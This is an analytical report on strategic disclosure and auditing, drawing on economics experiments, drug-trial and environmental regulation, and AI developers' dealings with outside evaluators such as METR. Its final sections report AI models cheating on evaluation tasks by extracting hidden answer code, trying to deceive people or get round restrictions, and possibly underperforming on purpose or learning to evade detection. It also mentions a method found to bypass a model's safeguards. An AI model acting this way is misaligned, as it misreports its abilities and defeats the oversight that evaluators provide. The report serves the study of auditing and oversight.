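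In the experiment, senders gained by showing favourable numbers and withholding unfavourable ones. Silence would have given them no advantage if everybody had reasoned as the theory requires. How much senders withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to do, and these expectations were accurate on average. Receivers also acted on their stated beliefs, but many weren't suspicious enough of a sender who showed nothing. A follow-up paper, *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, describes the senders as responding optimally to receivers who partly ignored the link between a number and the decision to show it.

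Subjects showed this lack of suspicion when they got no repeated feedback. *Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2018), a companion study, describes immediate and repeated feedback as crucial for bringing subjects to the unravelling outcome. Subjects also seemed to learn more when they played both roles.

The graded disclosure game gives an idea of how much a little credulity matters. Suppose the auditor gives a weight of n to the idea that silence means nothing, which would imply an estimate of 0.5, and a weight of 1 − n to the correct inference. If developers with margins below t stay silent, the auditor's estimate for them is 0.5n + (1 − n)t/2. A developer at the threshold is indifferent when this equals t, so

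t = n / (1 + n).

With n at 0.2, the most dangerous sixth of developers stay silent, and the auditor estimates their average margin at 0.17, twice the true figure of 0.083. These figures are calculated from the game, not measured in the experiment. The threshold was also a sixth when 4 per cent of developers had no finding to show, but in that case the auditor's estimate was correct on average.

### True reports that are hard to read

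A developer that has to disclose a bad finding can still bury it in a long report. In *Complex Disclosure*, senders had to truthfully report a secret whole number from 1 to 10, each equally likely, but could choose how hard the report was to read. The sender picked a report length from 1 to 20, and the computer generated that many random numbers between −10 and 10 that added up to the secret number. The receiver could read the answer directly from a report of length 1, but with a report of length 20 had to add up twenty positive and negative numbers and enter a guess within 60 seconds.

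Jin and colleagues ran the main version with 294 people aged 25 or under at a Harvard laboratory. Each played 30 rounds, in changing pairs and roles. After every round, both players saw the true number, the report length and the guess.

In theory, unravelling should eliminate long reports just as it eliminates silence, except from senders with a 1. But the average report was almost ten numbers long. Senders with a 1 or a 2 used 15 or more numbers in over 72 per cent of their reports, and senders with a 9 or a 10 used five or fewer about as often. Senders in the middle of the range used 15 or more in about a third of their reports.

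Senders with low numbers benefited from long reports. When the secret number was 1, receivers guessed about 2.2 on average. Senders with a 2 could expect to earn 71 per cent more than if every report had been plain, while receivers earned 30 to 33 per cent less.

Most receivers seemed to know what a long report meant. When asked after the game for the average number behind reports of 16 to 20 numbers, they gave answers that averaged 2.5. The true average was 3.6, so if anything they were too suspicious, and only 12.6 per cent of subjects overestimated it. Yet during the game, their guesses for the same kind of report had averaged 4.2.

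Jin and colleagues attribute much of the gap to overconfidence. A receiver who quickly adds up twenty numbers and gets 7 should suspect a mistake, because few senders with a 7 would send twenty numbers, but one who trusts the sum will guess 7 anyway. About a third of the 160 subjects who took an arithmetic test overestimated how well they had done.

Jin and colleagues tested whether this could explain the guesses by modelling a careful reader who knows how senders behave, makes the arithmetic errors seen in the test and allows for those errors correctly. They then added overconfidence at the level they had measured. The table gives the average error for long reports, with a plus sign where the guess is too high.

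| Secret number | Actual receivers | Careful reader | Overconfident reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | +0.77 | +0.71 | +0.75 |
| Middle | +0.10 | −0.18 | +0.02 |
| High | −0.89 | −1.66 | −0.90 |

For low numbers, the careful reader does almost as badly as the real readers. Errors near the bottom of the scale can't go much lower, so they tend to be too high, and confusion helps the worst senders even when the reader is properly suspicious.

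Suspicion matters more for senders with middling numbers. A careful receiver would assume worse numbers when these senders wrote long reports, which would give them a reason to write short ones. The receivers in the experiment didn't do this, so senders with middling numbers could write long reports, as senders with bad numbers did, and the chain of inference stopped there.

Feedback helped less than it had with silence. Receivers' shortfall from the best achievable payoff on medium and long reports fell from about 18 to about 13 per cent over the session. But senders were learning too, and those with a 1 used longer reports as the rounds went on. In the last ten rounds, the average length was still above ten for every number up to 5.

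Telling readers the odds may not solve the problem. In a second arithmetic test, the experimenters told seventy subjects how often each answer would come up, using the frequencies from the game's long reports. When the answer was 1, these subjects still guessed too high by 0.95 on average, compared with 1.33 in the game. The sample is too small to tell whether that difference is real.

### What this suggests about technical reports

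Some of the length of a report on an AI model's capabilities is necessary, whereas the complexity in the experiment served no purpose. The experiment's readers had one minute and could not ask questions, while an auditor has weeks and can send a report back. The auditor's task is also much harder than addition, and Jin and colleagues note that people tend to overrate themselves more as tasks get harder. Expertise might therefore protect an auditor less than one would hope, if it makes the auditor more confident in its own reading.

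Jin and colleagues conclude that a rule requiring simple reports can be as important as one requiring truthful ones. Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann reach a similar result with senders who can be vague but can't lie. In their model and experiment, requiring precision increases the information conveyed and benefits naive receivers.

This seems to conflict with the advice to ask developers for the whole test record, since a bad result is easier to hide in a fuller record. An auditor can ask for the whole record and also require a single table in a fixed format, with one row for each test giving the model version, the tools, the number of attempts, the number of successes and whether the safety filters were on. The auditor could then check the table against the logs.

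The auditor should also make its own analysis software a compulsory step. Jin and colleagues suggest offering receivers a calculator for a fee and expect that overconfident receivers would undervalue it. A confident auditor might likewise skip an optional tool.

A complex report doesn't prove that the results are bad, though. Jin and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Perez-Richet and Prady in which even senders with good results add complexity, because it can lead a certifier to lower its standard.

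### Evidence, talk and binding plans

*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2019) reviews earlier experiments on cheap talk, in which receivers cannot verify what senders tell them. Senders in these experiments reveal more than theory predicts, and receivers trust them too much. In experiments with verifiable evidence, senders reveal less than predicted. Evidence still conveys more than cheap talk, but the difference is smaller than theory implies.

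Fréchette and colleagues varied both whether senders could lie and how firmly they could commit to a reporting plan. One ball was drawn from an urn holding two blue balls and one red. The receiver earned $2 for guessing its colour correctly, and the sender earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red. In an audit, a red ball would correspond to a safe model, and a guess of red to clearing the model. One model in three would be safe, and the auditor would clear any model that was at least 50 per cent likely to be safe.

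Before the draw, the sender announced how they would report each colour. After seeing the ball, they could secretly change the plan. The computer followed the original plan with a probability of 20, 80 or 100 per cent, depending on the treatment, and otherwise used the revised one. In half the treatments, senders could send any message. In the other half, they could only name the true colour or send a blank. The subjects were 384 New York University students, who kept the same role for 25 rounds with full feedback. The analysis uses the last ten rounds.

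The sender in this experiment makes the commitment, and would correspond to a developer that adopts a reporting policy before running its tests. The table shows the predicted correlation between the ball and the guess, from 0 if the receiver learns nothing to 1 if it learns everything.

| Chance that the original plan stands | Sender can't lie | Sender can lie |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 1 | 0 |
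| 80 per cent | 0.57 | 0.5 |
| 100 per cent | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A binding plan helps the receiver when the sender can lie, because the sender can promise to be honest some of the time, but it hurts the receiver when the sender can't lie. A fully committed sender who can't lie does best by sending a blank for every red ball and half of the blue ones, and revealing the other half. A blank is then equally likely to mean red or blue, so the receiver guesses red, and the sender wins two-thirds of the time instead of one-third.

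A developer could try something similar with a blanket confidentiality policy. If it actually withheld its good results along with some of its bad ones, its silence would no longer suggest that its results were bad. An auditor should probably ask whether a developer that cites such a policy has ever broken it to announce a good result.

The students' behaviour moved in the predicted directions. Fréchette and colleagues scored plans and revisions by the correlation a perfectly reasoning receiver could achieve with each. In the 80 per cent treatments, senders who could lie scored 0.43 for their plans and 0.02 for their secret revisions, while senders who couldn't lie scored 0.83 and 0.99. Receivers also relied more on the announced plan when it was more likely to stand.

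However, the scores differed from the predictions. If senders had followed the predicted strategies, the two sets of plans would have scored about 0.60 and 0.71, so senders revealed less than predicted when they could lie and more than predicted when they couldn't. An aversion to lying can't explain this, since it would have made senders who could lie more honest than predicted. Fréchette and colleagues find that some senders are "commitment blind", meaning that they plan as if the plan would never bind them. These senders plan to lie about every blue ball when they can lie, and to show every red ball when they can't.

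Receivers learned more from evidence than from claims that couldn't be verified, even when senders were fully bound to a reporting policy, a case in which the theory predicts no difference. This strengthens the case for asking developers for evidence they can't fake, even if their reporting policy is binding.

### Labels that bad AI systems can also earn

Developers often disclose only partial evidence of a system's capabilities, such as a score on a public benchmark. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, tested how people use such evidence. They recruited 330 people online to make 30 decisions each about whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was genuine. Participants could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems. They learned immediately whether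 the answer was correct and earned 30 coins, or about ten US cents, for each correct answer.

Good systems were right 90 per cent of the time and bad ones, which the paper calls lemons, 15 per cent. Depending on the treatment, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons, and participants weren't told how many. Some groups saw no information about the systems. Others saw an accuracy label, which was high for every good system but also for a third of the lemons. A final group, with nine lemons, also saw a data-quality score that identified the good system with certainty. The first six groups had 50 people each, and the last had 30.

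Erlei and colleagues assumed, based on earlier studies, that people would be right about 55 per cent of the time on their own. The middle columns of the table are calculated from the design, and the last column shows the measured effect of the labels over ten decisions.

| Lemons in ten | Chance that a random system is right | Chance that a system with a high label is right | Extra coins earned with labels |
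|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68 per cent | 81 per cent | 36 |
| 6 | 45 per cent | 65 per cent | 24 |
| 9 | 23 per cent | 34 per cent | 8 (not statistically significant) |

With three lemons, the labels were worth about 1.2 extra correct answers in ten. They had no significant effect on how often people delegated. People earned more because they picked better systems, and this benefit shrank as lemons became more common.

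An auditor would need to be stricter than these consumers. Among systems with a high label, the share of lemons is one in eight, one in three or three in four, depending on the treatment. If lemons were dangerous models, an auditor who accepted at most a 10 per cent chance of danger couldn't clear a model on the label alone in any of the three treatments.

Participants with full information could identify the good system with certainty, but they delegated only 58 per cent of their decisions and earned about a fifth less than they could have. They still earned 91 more coins per ten decisions than people who faced the same nine low-quality systems without information. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and distrust of AI as possible reasons for the low delegation.

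After 30 decisions with immediate feedback, participants without labels still overestimated the number of lemons when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine. An auditor that starts with the wrong idea of how common dangerous models are might not correct it through experience alone.

The experimenters attached the labels themselves, so no seller decided what to reveal. The study therefore tested how people use incomplete evidence, but not how they would interpret a seller's decision to show no label.

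### Whether professional auditors would do better

None of these experiments used professional auditors or regulators as receivers, and experiments that do are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from studies of doctors using AI advice. Erlei and colleagues cite one study in which radiologists made better decisions when the AI's signal was certain but failed to adjust properly when it was uncertain, and another in which endoscopists combined AI advice with their own judgement rationally. Neither study involved anyone choosing what to hide from the doctors.

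Professional auditors have some advantages over students. They deal with the same few developers repeatedly and can remember which ones held something back, whereas the experimenters matched subjects anonymously to prevent them from building reputations. Auditors can also be trained to ask what is missing. But the receivers in *Complex Disclosure* already believed that senders used long reports to hide bad numbers, and they still guessed too high, so auditors would also need training to question their own reading of a report.

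Developers are likely to be more practised than student senders. In *Complex Disclosure*, senders with low numbers gave short, plain reports 16 per cent of the time, even though this reduced their payoff, and they did so as often in the second half of the session as in the first. Jin and colleagues find some signs that a social norm explains this, since the same people tended to reward plain reports with slightly generous guesses. A company with lawyers and a release date to meet may be less forthcoming than these students.

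Working alongside other auditors might weaken scrutiny. In *Coordinated Inattention and Disclosure Complexity*, Qu, Williams and colleagues (2025) studied a game in which players can pay attention to an extra disclosure but also want their answers to match other people's. Qu and colleagues found that subjects who could understand the disclosure were less likely to analyse it when they had to match others, especially if they thought the others wouldn't understand it. An evaluator that worries about being the only one to object to a model may likewise see little point in reading the appendix to a developer's report.

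The biggest disadvantage for auditors is probably slow feedback. A subject in *Complex Disclosure* judged about 15 reports in one session and learned the truth about each one almost immediately. An auditor that judges five models a year would take three years to judge that many, and it seldom finds out what a silent developer had found. It also can't infer much from an absence of incidents. If a dangerous model has a one in ten chance of causing a visible incident in its first year, an auditor that wrongly clears five of them has a 59 per cent chance of seeing no incidents in that time.

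Random checks could supply some of the missing feedback. Before each check, the auditor would write down how likely it thinks the silent developer is to be hiding something, and afterwards it would compare its estimates with what it found. It has to allow for the findings it misses. If 20 checks with a detection power of 0.5 uncover two hidden findings, the best guess is that four of the 20 developers were hiding one. An auditor that counted only the two would become too trusting.

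## Disclosure and audit in other industries

Laboratory experimenters know what each sender is hiding, but researchers who study real companies need another way to find out, such as a new law that makes every company disclose or a regulator's complete file. They have been able to compare what companies disclosed with what was true in food labelling, drug trials, pollution reporting and environmental auditing.

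### Salad dressing before and after compulsory labels

Salad dressing makers in the United States could choose whether to print a nutrition label until the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act made labels compulsory for most foods. *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios, 2000) uses label information and supermarket scanner data from before and after the change.

Before the law, every low-fat dressing had a label and most of the higher-fat ones didn't, which fits the theory of unravelling. But Mathios also found that fat content varied widely among the unlabelled dressings, whereas in theory only the fattest should have gone without a label.

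The salad dressings with the most fat lost significant sales once they had to disclose their fat content. If shoppers had already assumed that unlabeled dressings were the highest in fat, they would have learned nothing new from the label.

Makers probably left fat content off their labels because shoppers were too trusting, like the receivers in the laboratory experiments. Neither cost nor doubt about whether makers knew the fat content explains the omission well, because manufacturers can easily measure fat, everybody knows they can, and labels are cheap and credible. Some shoppers may also have bought dressing for its taste and ignored the fat, which would have given makers little reason to advertise a middling figure. But the fall in sales shows that many customers did care about fat.

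An AI auditor should be more suspicious than a shopper, and it can ask questions. Still, when disclosure was voluntary, companies disclosed only the best results, even in a market where claims were about as easy to prove as they ever are. The fat disclosure mandate also had an advantage that an AI rule would lack. Every manufacturer could measure fat by a standard method, so no company could avoid disclosing its product's fat content by not finding out what it was.

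### Restaurant grades

In 1998, Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grade cards for restaurants to display in their windows. Inspectors already scored restaurants, but customers could see little of what they found. Only about a quarter of restaurants had the equivalent of an A, and inspectors couldn't punish a restaurant for violations if its score was above 60.

Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that after restaurants began displaying hygiene grade cards, inspection scores rose, customers became more sensitive to hygiene, and fewer people went to hospital with foodborne illness. Customers switching to cleaner restaurants accounted for only part of the health improvement, so restaurants also seemed to have become cleaner.

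The 20 per cent fall in hospital admissions became a standard argument for disclosure rules, but it disappeared when Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader used better data and methods. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019) added more hospital records and new data on illnesses that doctors must report. Southern California had suffered the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history before grading began, so admissions there would have fallen anyway. Nearby counties that hadn't changed their grading showed the same apparent improvement.

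The criticism concerns illness and does not dispute the rise in scores. But a higher score is weaker evidence of a cleaner kitchen once the grade affects a restaurant's income, because an inspector may hesitate to take away an A over one point. In an article from his business school (Stanford GSB, 2005), Leslie warned that health insurers with a similar report card might chase the best grade even if the criteria were wrong for them.

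An AI developer with a published capability grade could train its model to fail the graded tests. This would be hard to notice from the harm alone, because serious AI incidents are rarer and more varied than hospital admissions for food poisoning. Those admissions are common enough to count, yet researchers still drew the wrong conclusions from them for sixteen years.

Restaurants also had much less control over the evidence than AI developers have. The county chose the test, carried it out and scored it, so the cards made public an auditor's findings rather than anything that only the restaurant knew.

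### Drug trials that never reached a journal

Drug companies hold results that outsiders can't see, and researchers have a nearly complete list of those results for antidepressants. For *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner, Matthews and colleagues obtained the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) reviews of 74 trials of 12 drugs, with 12,564 patients. They then searched the medical journals for each trial and asked the companies about any they couldn't find.

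| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as positive despite the verdict | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | n/a | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

The published articles covered 51 trials, of which 48 (94 per cent) appeared successful. The FDA judged 51 per cent of all the trials, published and unpublished, positive. The drugs also looked about a third more effective in the articles, where the average difference between drug and placebo was 0.41 standard deviations, compared with 0.31 in the FDA's data.

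Eleven articles each presented a disappointing trial as a success by highlighting a different outcome from the one the company had named in advance. Nine of them left out the original outcome. An auditor who only counted unpublished trials would have missed these cases, because the trials had been published.

Turner and colleagues could not determine how much of the non-publication was due to companies withholding papers and how much to journals rejecting them. AI developers publish most of their test reports themselves, so journal rejection cannot explain findings missing from those reports.

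The drug companies reported the same trials in full to the FDA and selectively to everybody else. A company has to register with the FDA every trial it intends to use in an application, and fix its methods of measurement and analysis beforehand. Afterwards it gives the FDA the raw data, and the agency's statisticians check the analysis. The difference in reporting is strong evidence for registering tests before running them, but registration may not explain all of it, because the FDA could also refuse to approve the drug.

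Reporting of antidepressant trials has since improved. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals had accurately reported 7 of the 15 unsuccessful trials, or 47 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for the older drugs on a slightly revised count. The published results exaggerated the newer drugs' effect by 0.05 standard deviations, down from 0.10 for the older drugs.

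One of the four drugs, vilazodone, closely resembles the model of hidden repetition. Its sponsors ran seven trials. Five failed, and only the two that succeeded appeared in journals. The drug's estimated effect was 0.28 standard deviations based on the journals, compared with 0.16 in the FDA's data. The FDA knew about all seven trials and approved the drug anyway, so full disclosure to an auditor doesn't guarantee a strict decision.

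Excluding vilazodone, the journals accurately reported seven of ten unsuccessful trials. With so few drugs, one company's publication policy can change the average substantially. Turner and colleagues think new rules on registration and reporting played a major role in the improvement, but lawsuits and bad publicity might have produced much of it without those rules.

### A public register with little enforcement

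The FDA's internal files helped doctors only when somebody found them. A 2007 law therefore requires companies and researchers to register many trials publicly on ClinicalTrials.gov and to post the results there, normally within a year of a trial's completion. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* notes that the law doesn't cover most of the register's more than 500,000 studies. Among others, the law exempts phase 1 trials, the earliest tests in people. An AI rule that similarly exempted early versions of a model would leave out some of the results that auditors most want to see.

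Compliance has been patchy. According to TechTarget's *FDA reminds sponsors, researchers to report clinical trial results* (2026), the FDA found that 29.6 per cent of the trials probably covered by the law had no posted results. In March it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers responsible for over 3,000 trials. The law firm King & Spalding points out that the FDA didn't say which years it had examined, so the figure can't show whether reporting is getting better or worse. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) catalogued 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved between 2016 and 2024 and found that, on average, their results took longer than the one-year limit to appear.

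Anyone can look up a registered clinical trial and see whether its results are overdue. The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* does this for the whole register because the FDA doesn't publicly track compliance. In the honesty condition, detection power is therefore close to 1, and the weak point is the penalty. The FDA can fine an offender up to $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million for a year's delay, but by April 2026 it had never collected a fine. Fierce Biotech's *FDA urges clinical trial sponsors to report the results of their studies* (2026) counted 232 preliminary notices in 13 years and only eight formal letters of noncompliance since 2021. Two more companies received noncompliance letters in October, as Russo (2026) reported in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*.

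A direct threat seems to work. The drug company Acceleron added the results of an abandoned cancer drug to the register after the FDA threatened it with a fine. Ocugen, whose eye drug had missed its main goals, submitted its data within the 30 days it was given.

Even a duty without fines may have some effect. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* found results in the register for 46 per cent of 1,091 university trials, compared with 77 per cent in earlier research on trials under a legal or funder's mandate. After five years, 19 per cent of the university trials had no published results, including conference posters. The comparison is rough, because drug companies run more of the trials under the mandate and have staff to handle the paperwork. In France, according to Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?*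 (2026), registers held results within three years for 69 per cent of the private trials completed in 2021 and 21 per cent of the public ones. Many of the missing results are therefore probably due to neglect rather than concealment. An auditor that treats every gap in a register as a hidden failure will sometimes be wrong, though a firm rule would give careless developers a reason to file on time.

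Companies are more reliable when the regulator asks for a specific study. In July 2026 RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, described research on studies that the FDA assigned to companies when it approved their drugs. Companies had completed the studies for nearly nine out of ten drugs, and most of the results were public. An AI auditor would likewise do better to list the results it wants before clearing a model than to rely on a general duty to post them afterwards.

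### Companies that report their own violations

Under its Audit Policy, the US Environmental Protection Agency waives the part of a company's fine that reflects how serious the violation was, provided the company found the problem independently of any inspection, disclosed it promptly and corrected it. The reduced penalty in the model of leniency works the same way.

*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared violations that companies reported under the EPA's self-audit policy with those the agency found through ordinary enforcement. The self-reported violations were typically minor. They more often concerned missing reports and less often concerned emissions.

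Companies may be hiding serious violations, but they may also report mostly minor ones because an internal audit can spot a missing form more easily than a leak. The EPA's policy also gives them less reason to report serious violations. A company that reports a missing form has to file it, whereas one that reports excess emissions may have to rebuild part of a plant, an expense the EPA can't waive. Similarly, an AI developer would have less reason to report a capability that could delay a release by months than to report a late document.

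Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, asked whether self-reporting is a sign of a well-run company. They found that regulators treated it as one and moved enforcement resources away from companies that reported themselves. These companies later improved their compliance and environmental performance, so Toffel and Short concluded that they had deserved the lighter treatment.

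The companies chose to come forward, and the better-run ones may have been more willing to do so. Self-reporting would then be a useful signal even if it caused none of the improvement. But the signal would lose some of its value if a regulator offered such generous leniency that badly run companies came forward too. This concern has some support in an earlier version of the research, from 2008. Toffel and Short found that companies that committed to policing themselves had fewer accidental releases of toxic pollution if they had clean records to begin with, but found no such evidence for facilities with more troubled histories.

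Studies disagree about what makes companies report their own violations. Some find that companies do so mostly when they fear discovery, which fits the theory that leniency can't replace checks. Other research found no link between inspections and use of the Audit Policy, but found that large companies used it more than small ones.

If an AI auditor checks a developer less after it volunteers a few findings, the developer could report trivial problems to reduce scrutiny of serious ones. With the numbers used earlier (clearance worth 100, a penalty of 400 and a detection power of 0.5), the auditor has to check 40 per cent of developers that report nothing to deter them from hiding serious findings. If it halves that rate for developers that have reported something, such a developer's expected loss from hiding a serious finding is only 50, compared with 100 from disclosing it. The auditor can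 prevent this by relaxing its checks only in the area where the developer made a serious disclosure, and only if the developer's past record is good.

### Who hires the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to hire and pay the private auditors who measured their pollution for the state regulator. An auditor that reported high pollution risked losing the plant's business. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that tested a different arrangement.

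The experiment covered all 473 plants subject to audits in two heavily polluted industrial areas, around Ahmedabad and Surat. According to 3ie, an organisation that supports evaluations of development programmes, 233 plants joined the new system and the rest kept the old one. The new system changed several things together:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the cost of measuring pollution and leave a modest profit.
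- Independent technical agencies went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the readings.
- In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were typically higher. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, and the plants then reduced their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation. That reduction was modest compared with the differences between plants, but the experiment had changed only the auditors' incentives. Duflo and colleagues conclude that such reforms can make reports more accurate and regulation more effective.

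The experiment can't separate the effects of the changes, because the same plants got all of them. The bonus started a year later than the rest, but by then the auditors also had a year's experience of repeat visits. To see why the distinction matters, suppose an auditor that reports a false reading saves 5 by not measuring properly and, if the plant is its customer, gains another 10 in future business. Suppose also that a repeat visit has a 20 per cent chance of exposing the auditor, which would cost it 40.

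| Arrangement | Gain from a false reading | Expected loss | Auditor's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant hires the auditor, no repeat visits | 15 | 0 | false reading |
| Plant hires the auditor, repeat visits | 15 | 8 | false reading |
| Random assignment and central pay, no repeat visits | 5 | 0 | false reading |
| Random assignment and central pay, repeat visits | 5 | 8 | true reading |

With these invented numbers, only the combination works. If the auditor lost 100 from being exposed instead of 40, repeat visits alone would be enough, and the plants could go on hiring their own auditors. The results from Gujarat are consistent with both cases. Anyone who copied only the central payment, perhaps because it is the easiest part to set up, would be guessing that it works without the rest.

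The same conflict of interest arises in AI when a developer picks its own evaluator, because the developer can also decide who gets the next contract. Random assignment is harder to apply to AI because it needs a pool of auditors who can all do the job, and an expert in biological weapons can't replace an expert in cyberattacks. A central body could still pay the evaluators and choose among the few who are qualified in each field. Repeat tests look easier to arrange than in Gujarat, because a second evaluator can run the same test on an identical copy of the model, whereas a factory's emissions change from day to day.

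The Gujarat auditors took their own readings instead of relying on the plants to provide earlier ones, so the experiment is evidence about whether auditors report what they find, not whether companies disclose what they know. An independent AI evaluator with no stake in the result could still miss a finding that the developer didn't disclose.

### When nobody can settle the question later

All these studies rely on previously agreed measures, such as grams of fat, points on a hygiene inspection, the main outcome of a trial or a legal limit on emissions. Researchers or officials could also check the reported results later. In Gujarat, second readings across hundreds of plants were far above the auditors' figures, and chance could not plausibly explain the difference.

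AI capabilities often differ from what auditors check in other industries because the results depend on the tester's tools and prompts. If an auditor gets a model to break into computer systems far more often than its developer reported a year earlier, the developer may have hidden a result, or the auditor may simply have better tools and prompts. Only the developer's records can show which. A large gap is much harder to explain away if a second evaluator repeats the test within days, using the same tools and model version.

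The Gujarat experiment had 473 plants, but only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models. That is too few to learn much from randomly assigning half of them to a new audit system and comparing averages. Researchers could instead randomise by test, for example by rerunning the tests behind a random sample of each developer's reported results, and then look for scores that cluster just on the safe side of a threshold.

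The antidepressant studies may be the easiest to imitate. An evaluator with access to a developer's internal records could list every dangerous-capability test run on a model and compare the list with the published report to measure what the public isn't told. The comparison would miss findings that staff kept out of the records, just as the EPA's data miss violations that neither the companies nor the inspectors reported.

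## What AI developers have told outside evaluators

Most of the public record of what AI developers tell outsiders comes from one evaluator, METR. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations, 12 of which METR carried out in partnership with the developer. The other three covered models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, which did not take part. In early 2025 METR's partners gave it test scores, and by 2026 they were giving its staff desks and internal documents. They have usually kept some say over what is made public.

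### Scores, answers and advice

OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, released with the model in February 2025, reported no significant increase in safety risk over existing models. OpenAI also shared test results with METR, which ran preliminary tests of its own. METR (2025) agreed that GPT-4.5 was unlikely to pose large risks, but based that view mainly on its general understanding of what current models can and can't do. METR said that neither its own tests nor OpenAI's results were enough to rule out every large-scale risk, partly because testing before release doesn't address what a company does with a model internally.

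OpenAI's scores seem to have had little influence. The theory would predict this when an evaluator sees a few favourable results but doesn't know how many tests the developer ran or how hard it tried.

METR got access to GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, four weeks before its release. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* describes this as apparently the longest documented period for any recent model. OpenAI also answered questions and completed what METR called an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading.

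A checklist has an advantage over a folder of results that the developer compiles, because the evaluator can see which questions the developer leaves blank. The evaluator still has to trust the developer's answers. METR also had some evidence of its own from an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning, which suggested that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose.

Outsiders can't repeat METR's judgement that the answers to its checklist were reassuring, because they don't know exactly what it asked. Sato, writing for METR on the forum LessWrong, said that the public report left out the checklist's exact wording, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some background on an interim report to OpenAI. He added that none of this had affected METR's conclusions or tone.

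OpenAI has sometimes shown evaluators its methods instead of asking them to repeat its tests. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI trained it to develop dangerous abilities to see how capable a malicious user could make it. Few outsiders could have run that experiment, so OpenAI invited evaluators to criticise its methods. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that their comments changed the experiment, and that the company published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. Publishing this is useful because readers can see where the evaluators and the developer disagreed.

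Developers can also tell evaluators how to get the most out of a model. OpenAI says in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) that it gives evaluators specific guidance on this, and access to the model's reasoning where they need it to check for deception or deliberate underperformance. Such guidance raises the scores that count against the model, so a developer that cared only about getting the model cleared would withhold it. Offering it is some evidence of good faith, though evaluators can't easily tell whether they are getting the company's best advice.

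The same document describes two tests by the UK AI Security Institute. In a simulated network attack, the institute raised the limit on tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, from 10 million to 100 million. Performance improved by up to 59 per cent and was still rising at the higher limit. An evaluator that can't afford the larger budget, or doesn't know that it matters, would overstate the model's margin of safety.

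The other test concerned the safeguards on GPT-5.5. OpenAI supplied the harmful requests, and the institute found a single method of getting the model to answer them. The result was bad for OpenAI even though it could have picked easy requests, and OpenAI repeated the finding in its own publication.

### When the evaluator's own measurement fails

METR normally estimates a model's time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR couldn't measure this properly for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the result depended almost entirely on how it counted the model's attempts to cheat. The model cheated in more of the tasks than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the answer.

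| Treatment of attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. For an earlier model, GPT-5.4, excluding successes that came from cheating only roughly halved the estimate, from about 13 hours to about 6.

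METR nevertheless concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research and didn't reach the Critical level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. METR was thus relying partly on OpenAI's evidence at the point where it had the least of its own for comparison.

If OpenAI chose which scores to share, METR would have needed to know how many others existed before it could draw conclusions from the missing ones. Coding scores have a partial safeguard, because OpenAI markets its models on their coding ability and would have had trouble showing weak scores to an evaluator and strong ones to customers. That safeguard doesn't extend to abilities nobody pays for, such as help with a biological weapon.

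OpenAI also gave METR a version of Sol without its usual safeguards, access to the model's raw reasoning, updated answers to an earlier questionnaire and reports of internal incidents. In some incidents, the model had tried to deceive people or get round restrictions. METR found these reports reassuring, since a company that catches overt misbehaviour would probably catch something worse.

That inference assumes that OpenAI's monitoring works and that the company would report a much worse incident. The incidents support the first assumption better than the second, because a company may volunteer the findings that are easiest to reveal. METR said that if later models misbehaved much less, it might worry more, because they could have learned to avoid detection. It said that only deep access to a company's internal systems would settle the question.

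### Who approves the report and who pays

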